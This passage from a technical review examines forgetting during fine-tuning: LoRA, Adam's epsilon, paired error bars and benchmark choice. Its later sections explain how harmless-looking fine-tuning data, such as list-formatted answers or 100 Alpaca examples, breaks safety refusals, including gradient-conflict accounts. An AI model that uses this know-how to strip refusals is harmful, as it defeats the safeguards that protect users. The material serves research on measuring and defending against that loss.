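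An experiment on trivial data should treat replay as a separate condition, not a default. If replay removes the damage from the "42" file, the damage was preventable, but its cause could still be the repetition, the form of the answer or the learning rate.

### Does LoRA protect a model?

LoRA's reputation for limiting forgetting comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, with a separate learning-rate sweep for each method. After training on code instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of commonsense and science, compared with 50.9% for the model trained with rank-64 LoRA. Rank-64 LoRA also learned less about programming, but rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. In mathematics, rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning,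 which offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in their 205-million-parameter model. However, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. Their result shows that learning less doesn't guarantee forgetting less, but it doesn't show how LoRA compares when it is well tuned.

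Bansal and Sanghavi got mixed results when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA preserved OLMo-1B's earlier abilities better, with an average of 28.2 compared with 23.6. But it preserved less when they trained a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medical questions. The model's coding score fell from 46.6 to 40.9 with LoRA, while full fine-tuning left it at 47.1.

LoRA's training settings explain some of this disagreement. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. But some combinations of learning rate and α, the factor that scales LoRA's added weights, made it forget more. The researchers traced the forgetting to a few strong new directions in the weight matrices that were unlike any in the original model. Shrinking these directions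 after training restored much of what the model had lost, with little effect on the new task.

Forgetting also depends on which layers LoRA trains. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Korean text. Forgetting rose 23-fold when they also trained the output layer, which LoRA normally leaves fixed. Describing a method only as "LoRA" therefore omits the rank, α, learning rate and trained layers, any of which could change the result. The "42" file would be useful for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, because both should learn its one constant answer completely, so any difference in forgetting could not come from a difference in learning.

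### Why Adam can keep moving the weights

Most of these experiments used Adam or its variant AdamW, which do not simply multiply the gradient by the learning rate. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

change in weight = −η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, and m̂ and v̂ are the averages after a correction for starting at zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), who introduced the method in *Adam*, recommend β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. They point out that the step does not depend on the scale of the gradients. If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, so do m̂ and √v̂, and their ratio stays the same.

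Only ε limits this effect. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ produces steps that are 99% of η, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ produces steps that are 50%, and a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ produces steps that are 1%. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the distribution of Adam's updates kept the same shape at every gradient scale well above ε. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) notes that the update does not approach zero until ε dominates the denominator.

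Small gradients therefore don't guarantee that the "42" file is harmless. With Adam, the first update on that file can be almost as large as in the "43" run, even if the model already answers "42" with near certainty.

Kingma and Ba explain that Adam's steps normally shrink near a solution, because gradients from different batches start to disagree and m̂ averages out towards zero. In the "42" file every batch is identical, which removes that source of disagreement. The loss also keeps falling slightly as the probability of "42" approaches 1, so the gradient can keep pointing the same way.

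Adam's running average of past squared gradients, v̂, can also shrink its steps. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 for the first 20 updates and 0.001 afterwards, roughly as one might expect in the "43" run once the model has learned its answer. At update 600, v̂ still reflects the large early gradients, and each step is only about 0.6% of η. With β₂ = 0.95, the early gradients fade from the average much sooner, and steps return to about 70% of η about 260 updates after the gradient falls. Whether Adam keeps moving the weights after the task is learned therefore depends on β₂ and the length of the run, as well as on the loss. A schedule that lowers the learning rate towards zero also limits late movement.

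Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this rescaling causes forgetting. The output layer has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Training lowers the score of every token except the target, so the score of a token that never appears in the data gets a small downward push at every position. Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest over 100,000 other tokens. The gradient on each of their scores is then about 10⁻⁷. If the gradients on a token's weights are about as large, Adam turns them into steps of 91% of η.

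To test this, Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output layer only, which reduces such a step to 0.1% of η. In seven experiments with Korean text, on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reliably reducing what the models learned. On ordinary English instructions it removed only 6% to 15%, because few tokens were missing from the data. The effect could be large for the "42" file, because its answers leave out nearly the whole vocabulary. The experiments did not include such a file, but repeating the "42" run with a higher ε would test this with little compute.

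In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), fine-tuning with methods based on Muon, a newer optimiser, caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW at the same fine-tuning loss. The models were originally trained with AdamW, so switching optimisers may itself have caused some of the difference.

### A procedure for measuring the trade-off

Joshi and colleagues propose a search that finds good settings in four runs instead of 21. It moves to lower learning rates whenever forgetting exceeds 2 points, so it skips most of the settings that an experiment on damage needs to test. A fuller procedure for the 600-update "42" run could go as follows.

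1. Sweep the learning rate from a level that barely changes the model to one that clearly harms it. Joshi and colleagues used seven rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, with three random seeds each. Keep the starting checkpoint, the batch size, the number of updates and the optimiser's settings fixed.
2. Save checkpoints often at the start, for example after 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 600 updates. Hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, as Rofin and colleagues did. If the rate falls during the run, a checkpoint from the middle is not equivalent to a shorter run that has finished. These checkpoints also show whether early stopping would have avoided the damage, a question that matters for emergent misalignment too.
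3. Record the first checkpoint at which the model has learned the task, using a threshold fixed in advance, such as a probability of 0.99 for the complete answer. For a model that already gives the bare number, this is update 0, and everything after it is training with nothing left to learn.
4. Test earlier abilities at every checkpoint. Seven rates, eight checkpoints and three seeds make 168 evaluations, so a small set of tests may have to do for most of them. For Joshi and colleagues, MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories. That supports using the three tests to rank runs, but estimating the size of a loss still calls for the full set at selected checkpoints.
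5. Plot earlier abilities against the loss on the new task, with one line per learning rate, and report all the lines, including those from rates that nobody would use in practice.

An experimenter who has such curves for two datasets can compare the datasets at the same learning rate and the same degree of learning. If one does more damage at every rate, it is the more harmful one for that model. If the order changes with the rate, the experimenter has to state the rate when claiming that one dataset is worse.

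## Measuring the loss of knowledge and reasoning

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 740 after. Ninety questions are newly wrong and 30 are newly right, so the net loss is 60 questions, or 6 percentage points. To find out whether chance could explain a loss of this size, give each question −1 if it is newly wrong, +1 if it is newly right and 0 if nothing changed. With b newly wrong and c newly right answers among n questions, the standard error of the average is

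SE = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n = √(0.12 − 0.0036) / √1000 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points. This is the paired standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends whenever two models answer the same questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the loss is probably between 3.9 and 8.1 points. Treating the two scores as results from separate tests would give a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from 2.3 to 9.7. The extra precision costs nothing, provided the experimenter saves the result for every question and not only the total.

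The average score also doesn't show how many individual results changed. The model now fails 11% of the questions it used to get right. A model with 200 newly wrong and 140 newly right answers would have the same 6-point loss, even though its results changed on a third of the test.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for measuring changes in knowledge item by item, because one piece of knowledge cannot replace another. If a model forgets one US president's name, learning another's does not make up for the loss. They call the share of items that go from right to wrong "forgetting" and the share that go from wrong to right "backward transfer".

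### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are only luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, its lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the test. With accuracy a₀ before fine-tuning and a₁ after, they estimate the share of questions that turn from right to wrong by chance as

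(1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

With four options, the estimate in the example is 0.2 × 0.26 / 3, or 1.7%. Subtracting it leaves 7.3% forgetting. The estimate for changes in the other direction is the same, so backward transfer is 1.3% and the net loss is still 6 points.

This correction is probably too small, because it assumes that a question the model had to guess before is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards, whereas hard questions usually stay hard. Under the same assumptions, an unchanged model that scores 80% on both of two runs guesses on 26.7% of the questions, and 5% of all questions go from right to wrong between the runs. The formula removes only 1.3%, so the model appears to have forgotten 3.7%.

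The error may be smaller in practice, since real models often repeat the same guess. Harmon and colleagues think training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, which showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. When they counted only questions on which two runs of each model agreed, they found the same overall trends. A more direct safeguard is to test the original model twice and count the changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because any difference must be noise.

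### Forgetting by training stage and amount of data

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nearly 30 pairs of published models, each pair being one model before and after a training stage, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. The table gives overall results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as percentages of questions, corrected for guessing.

| Training stage | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
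|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | R1 Distill Qwen | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning training from a chat model, little data | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| The same, much varied data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
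| The same, much code data | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| The same, much mathematics data | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most stages caused forgetting that the study classes as low (under 10%) or moderate (10% to 20%). Instruction tuning and reasoning training also produced large gains in mathematics, some of which probably came from better use of existing knowledge. Losses were often largest in the culture category, reaching 25.3% when Llama 3.1 8B was instruction-tuned, but that category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

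The amount of data had a less consistent effect than its variety. Chat models given a small amount of reasoning data forgot between 2.6% and 7.7%, while those given a large amount forgot between 1.3% and 28.8%. Training on a narrow subject usually did more harm than training on a mixture. The finished models being compared also differed in starting point and training settings, so the comparisons can suggest that narrow data is harmful but can't isolate its effect. None of the datasets was nearly as narrow as the "42" file.

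Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. Models trained on code sometimes put a correct answer inside a program, where the scoring software failed to find it. Others gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues used a language model to rescore the answers of models trained from base models, which reduced the apparent losses of the worst outlier but left the trends unchanged. The rescoring model was given the reference answer, which might have made it too generous. It is safer to have a model extract the answer without the reference, then compare the two.

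### Losses that knowledge tests miss

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for damage beyond the loss of knowledge. They fine-tuned seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general instructions. Their 30 benchmarks cover what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They report changes as percentages of the original score, so a fall from 50 to 45 points counts as −10%.

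After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. The table shows the average changes for two model families after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture.

| What the tests measured | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills, including mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% |
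| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and detail of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |

Robustness also declined, with Llama's multilingual performance falling by 29.4%. Gemma's tendency to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 54.9%. The Qwen models were generally more stable. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, did less damage than supervised fine-tuning and reversed some of the damage when applied afterwards.

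Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic change that makes the model worse to use, and they acknowledge that some of the changes they measure may be harmless or even welcome. A lawyer, for example, may want shorter answers. An experiment on lost ability should therefore report answer length separately from accuracy. Similarly, when Kaplan measured harmful tendencies, an overall average missed a shift that was clear on particular dimensions.

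The two large studies differ on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues generally found that they do, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. Thede and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, so the learning rate may have been harsher for some model sizes than for others. Neither result justifies assuming that fine-tuning won't damage a large model.

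### Which tests to include

For trivial data, the most useful tests differ in how much the model has to write and how strictly the format matters.

| Kind of test | Examples | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer knowledge | MMLU-Pro, PopQA | Brief answers are enough, so a loss is less likely to come from brevity |
| Long reasoning | GSM8K, MATH | The model must work through several steps before answering |
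| Instruction following | IFEval | A program can check whether the answer obeys explicit constraints |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | Running the program tests the result, whatever its wording |
| Several-turn conversation | Second turn of MT-Bench, StructFlowBench | The model must remember and act on earlier turns |

A fine-tuned model can retain knowledge while getting worse at mathematics, so the first two rows need separate scores. The same set should include a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

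For multiple-choice knowledge questions, the experimenter can read each option's probability directly from the model instead of having it write an answer. Miller recommends this for tests that require no written reasoning, because it removes sampling noise. It also removes most problems with extracting the answer, though fine-tuning could still change the model's preference for certain letters or wordings.

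Reasoning scores are more informative when broken down by the number of steps. In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) translated solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems into short programs and used the number of code blocks as an approximate step count. They then extended the programs to create longer problems. Every model they tested became less accurate as the number of steps rose. A model that loses five points on two-step problems and 30 on eight-step problems has a different fault from one that loses 15 on both, even if their averages match.

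### When a short answer looks like lost reasoning

A model that has learned to skip its working may fail a word problem it could still solve by writing out the steps. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs (2025)* reports that when the prompt asked for a brief answer, leading models of the time remained effective only on two-step problems. Their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, even in grade-school mathematics.

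*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found a much smaller drop in accuracy. Telling reasoning models to use as few tokens as possible lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 points. But the models still wrote 37% to 62% as many tokens as usual, so they had not stopped reasoning. Fine-tuning on answers without steps could suppress written reasoning more completely than a prompt does.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* separates skipped reasoning from failed reasoning by sorting outputs according to whether the reasoning section is valid, empty, missing or cut off. After Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on chemistry answers, its GSM8K accuracy was 80%. The model produced valid reasoning on 60% of the questions and got 98% of those right, which implies about 53% accuracy on the rest. It may have kept reasoning mainly on easy questions, so the 98% alone doesn't prove its ability was intact. Comparing the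 original model's accuracy on the same two groups of questions would test this.

Shorter answers after fine-tuning are a useful warning sign of capability loss, but they don't prove it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six chat models on each of ten categories of code. All 60 fine-tuned models wrote shorter GSM8K answers than the originals. Qwen2.5 7B's average answer fell from 193 tokens to 149, yet its score rose by 7.1 points, while Qwen1.5 7B's average fell from 169 to 114 and its score dropped by 5.9.

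A limit on answer length can also reverse a result. Qwen2.5 7B trained on two categories of code beat the original model by 8.5 points on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens, but scored below it with a limit of 1,024. The shorter limit probably cut off fewer of the fine-tuned model's answers because they were shorter, which made that model look better than it was. A short limit could hide a real loss in an experiment on the "42" file.

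Scoring software can reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues found one answer that correctly calculated 15 but was marked wrong because the software picked up a number from an unfinished closing summary. Another answer never finished the calculation but was marked correct because the software took a step number, 4, as the final answer. Some of the newly failing HumanEval programs had problems with indentation or with helper code from the prompt, which are different faults from choosing the wrong algorithm.

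To catch such problems, the experimenter should read a random sample of newly wrong and newly right answers without knowing which model wrote them. The experimenter should also record every answer's length, whether it contains working, and whether it ended naturally or hit the limit, then rescore all the answers from both models with a second extraction rule. When Yu and colleagues rescored answers this way on GSM8K, all 60 changes kept the same direction, but the new rule marked 440 previously correct answers wrong and no previously wrong answers correct. A second rule therefore tests whether a conclusion depends on the scorer, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

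It also helps to test the original model with instructions to give only the final answer. If its score falls as far as the fine-tuned model's, the shorter responses alone could explain the loss.

### How many questions and training runs are enough

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the drop and on how many results change. If δ is the drop and q is the share of questions that change in either direction, Miller's formula for one answer per question becomes

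n = 7.85 · (q − δ²) / δ²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5% significance level. The table gives approximate numbers.

| Real drop | Questions if 12% of results change | Questions if 30% change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 230 |
| 6 points | 250 | 650 |
| 3 points | 1,040 | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 9,400 | 23,500 |

The 100-problem test in the opening experiment can detect a large drop but gives only a rough estimate of its size. If the score fell from 70 to 55 because 20 answers became wrong and five became right, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 6 to 24 points.

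Answering each question several times and averaging the results reduces sampling noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval's 164 questions, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Combining pairing with averaging reduces this to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models. Averaging cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for averaging because, as Miller explains, it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

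Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. One test in Miller's paper has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. Treating each problem and its translations as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Paraphrases of one question and exercises generated from one template are related in the same way.

Estimating how much the result varies between training runs requires training the model several times with different seeds, not just adding test questions. Harmon and colleagues used at least three evaluation seeds and Thede and colleagues used three, but these seeds only repeat the test on the same trained model. Suppose the drops from separate training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% margin around their average is then about 5 points with three runs, 2.5 with five and 1.4 with ten. Under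 that assumption, three runs can support a claimed drop of 6 points, but a drop of 3 points needs five runs and a drop of 1.5 points needs ten. The experimenter must measure the actual standard deviation and still use enough questions.

Testing many abilities also raises the risk of false positives. With 20 independent tests and no real change, one significant result is expected on average at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this across all the comparisons and also calculates sample sizes and errors for grouped questions.

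A result of "no significant drop" also needs a margin. If 40 answers among 1,000 are newly wrong and 35 are newly right, the net loss is 0.5 points, but the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.2 points. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change could have gone undetected and checking the test on models with known amounts of damage. In a learning-rate sweep, the run at the highest rate can be a rough check of this kind. If the chosen tests show no loss even in that run, finding none at lower rates is weak evidence that the model lost nothing.

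## Why harmless training data weakens refusals

In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning it for particular products. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They trained both models for one epoch on two public collections of everyday instructions, Alpaca (written by a model) and Dolly (written by people), and gave them 330 harmful instructions before and after. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as compliance. Training on Alpaca raised the harmful-compliance rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2 7B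 Chat.

In both models, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests. Adding examples of refusals to Alpaca helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with 19.7% of the harmful instructions when the training data included 500 of these examples, and with 22.1% when it included 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, but they did not try to separate the two explanations.

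### Results on newer models

The effect persists in newer models, but its size and direction vary. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, had Gemini write 1,000 harmless questions with answers and translated them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to train six small chat models on each language version, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. The table shows how often the smallest model of each family complied with the English requests, averaged over three training runs.

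| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model had simply deteriorated. The test language also matters. After training in Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B complied more often in English but less often in Hindi, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed on the English test after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

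Scores on a short version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not reliably indicate weakened refusals. As compliance rose, Gemma 3 1B tended to score higher and Llama 3.2 1B tended to score lower. The main experiments used models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the larger models in each family generally changed less.

Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters can still lose nearly all their refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the released chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, after giving some copies extra supervised training on safety examples. They measured compliance on Qi and colleagues' HEx-PHI benchmark.

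| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | 100 Alpaca examples | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% |

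The highest figure, 85.7%, comes from a model whose perfect starting score depended on 256 added examples, but the released Llama reached 75.4% without them. Guo and colleagues also aligned a copy of Llama with DPO, a form of preference optimisation, and its rate rose from 0% to 67.0%, so the fragility is not limited to models that learned to refuse by copying refusals. They did not apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues tested had been through it and also became less safe. Guo and colleagues' result is not direct evidence about models much larger than 8 billion parameters, or about languages other than English.

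A more serious limit is that with LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples left both released chat models complying slightly less than before. The collapse came from full fine-tuning, at a learning rate that had caused severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments too. A hundred harmless examples can therefore destroy a model's refusals, but the outcome depends heavily on how the model is trained.

### Examples that pull against refusals

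One explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in a direction that makes refusals less likely. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a new training example and r the gradient of the loss on a refusal. After one small step of plain gradient descent on the new example, with learning rate η,

change in the loss on the refusal ≈ −η (g · r)

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g = (3, 1) and r = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the loss on the refusal rises by η and the refusal becomes less likely. Researchers call a negative dot product gradient conflict. If the dot product were positive, training on the new example would strengthen the refusal.

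He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched ordinary data for harmless examples that weaken refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of their 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. It complied with about 70% after training on 100 Alpaca examples that affected the model much as harmful examples do, despite their harmless content. Training on the full Alpaca dataset did less damage, raising compliance to 34.6%.

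Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics. A hundred random list examples led to 39.4% compliance, and a hundred examples of calculations and unit conversions led to 56.3%. In the comparison most relevant to trivial data, He and colleagues kept the same random questions but rewrote the answers as lists, and compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The content was still harmless, so the form of the answers must have caused the increase. He and colleagues suggest that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a response, and that a model trained to open with "1." becomes less inclined to open with "I'm sorry". Every answer in the "42" file also opens with a digit, but it is unclear whether a habit learned on one addition question would carry over to harmful requests.

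Results from He and colleagues suggest that the damage from a harmless example depends on how it shifts the balance between complying and refusing, not only on how closely it resembles harmful examples. When they ranked Alpaca examples by resemblance alone, fine-tuning on the most similar ones led to 46.6% compliance with harmful requests, compared with 53.1% for the least similar. On Dolly, the figures were 4.9% and 47.9%. The ranking predicted the damage only when it also took account of the model's safe responses. The lowest-ranked Alpaca examples then led to 3.8% compliance.

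Guo and colleagues think gradient conflict is not the main cause, because random and low-conflict examples both broke refusals in their experiments. They overstate their results when they call the damage from the different subsets comparable. They used two published rankings, and their table compares only random and low-conflict examples, although they also mention high-conflict ones. With the ranking based on He and colleagues' work, compliance rose to 53–55% after training on low-conflict examples and 63–83% after training on random ones. With the other ranking, low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in two of three models and more in the third.

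The ranking that Guo and colleagues took from He and colleagues seems to be the one based only on similarity to harmful examples, which failed to sort Alpaca in the original study. The test's "low-conflict" examples may therefore have conflicted with refusals quite a lot. The experiment shows that unusual examples aren't needed to cause a collapse, but it doesn't rule out that ordinary examples routinely conflict with refusals.

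Removing suspect examples is a more practical test. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They discarded the fifth that matched most closely and trained three small models on the rest. In their safety test, each harmful request is followed by a suffix that an algorithm has optimised to make the model comply, so the rates are not comparable with those above.

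| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Fifth removed by a model that reads the text | Fifth removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing the suspect fifth of the examples, selected by gradient, lowered the rate at which models complied with harmful requests by 7 to 11 percentage points, mostly without hurting general ability. (The reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative to the starting rate.) Removing the examples that a model judged worst from their text had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the harm is not visible in the content. After the gradient-based removal, the models still complied 30% to 41% of the time, so the removed examples account for only part of their weakness.

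Simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems were over-represented among the examples Reddy and colleagues removed, while problems with explicit algebra tended to be kept. Length does not fully explain this pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 main subsets. The researchers suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but stress that their evidence is only a pattern in the discarded data. This idea is easy to test with the "42" file by comparing answers that give only the number with answers that show the addition.

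### Curvature in the path of training

Gradient conflict is a property of a single step, but an update could be harmless at the start of training and become harmful later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied overtrained models, developed this possibility mathematically in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*.

Training on unrelated material often weakens refusals, which is puzzling because refusals appear to depend on a small part of the network. Deleting a particular 3% of the weights can destroy them, while deleting a random 3% has little effect. If refusals are sensitive to 1,000 directions in a space of a billion weights, a random update would put only about a millionth of its squared length into those directions, so training on unrelated material ought to leave refusals intact.

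Their answer is that the gradient turns as the weights move. A model with two weights is enough to see how. Weight a serves the new task, weight s affects refusals, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −a − c·a·s

At the start, the gradient with respect to s is zero, so the first step doesn't affect refusals. Training then raises a to roughly t after time t. This makes the gradient with respect to s −c·t, so s drifts to about c·t²/2. If the loss on refusals is ½λs², where λ measures how sensitive they are to s, it grows to λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16.

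Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for the early part of training. They conclude that the loss of safety is structurally inevitable, but their proof depends on the assumption that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss (c in the example) bends the path towards the sensitive directions. They did not measure this because it requires too much computation for a large model. The proof also describes continuous gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales every step.

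They did measure how far the finished weight change overlapped with directions that matter for safe answers. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for harmful answers and for bad medical or financial advice than for dialogue summaries, random Alpaca examples and random school mathematics. However, it did not single out a set of Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. With LoRA, overlap and harmfulness showed no clear relationship. They measured the overlap after training, so even where it tracked harmfulness, it cannot show whether the weights moved towards the sensitive directions from the start or curved towards them along the way.

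Frequent early checkpoints might show whether the first gradient already conflicts with refusals. If it does, the same theory predicts that damage grows with the square of training time, so doubling the number of updates multiplies the damage by four, rather than the 16 predicted otherwise. The natural measure of damage is the KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests that it refused, since compliance rates are too coarse to show the first small changes. The test would need a constant learning rate and, ideally, plain gradient descent. It would also need checkpoints from before compliance levels off, which happened by 100 examples in several of Guo and colleagues' runs, because the two growth rates can't be distinguished after that.

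### From recognising a harmful request to refusing it

Guo and colleagues propose instead that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but that training disrupts the late stage of processing that turns recognition into a refusal, which they call routing. They support this with a comparison between abilities, three kinds of internal measurement and recovery experiments.

The comparison is meant to show that the model has not lost knowledge in general. Guo and colleagues first trained each model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on 100 Alpaca examples. They summarise the resulting loss as about 10%. Llama's accuracy fell 13.5 points, from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's fell 4.7 points, from 96.1% to 91.4%. Refusals clearly declined more. But the three Llama variants in the main experiment also lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU after 100 examples, which is more than the mild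 decline the paper describes. Qwen's losses of 3 to 5 points fit that description better. After 5,000 examples, the Llama variants scored between 28% and 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Guo and colleagues' first internal measurement was sharpness, or how strongly a small change in a layer's weights can affect the model's refusals. They estimated it from gradients on harmful requests paired with refusals. Safety training had reduced sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. Sharpness for science answers rose 1.2-fold there.

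They interpret this as fine-tuning making the refusal pathway fragile, but the drop in refusals could instead have caused the rise in sharpness. If the probability of a refusal's first token falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the gradient on that token's score becomes ten times as large. The sharpness estimate depends on the square of the gradient, which becomes a hundred times as large. Sharpness would therefore tend to rise in any model that had become less likely to refuse, whatever the reason. This does not explain why sharpness rose only in the last layers, so that finding still favours their account.

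They also applied the model's output step to its internal state after each layer, to see which words it would favour if processing stopped there. In the safe model, words that open a refusal overtook words that open a compliant answer in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. This is the best evidence that the model still recognised the requests, though it depends on a list of opening words the researchers chose in advance.

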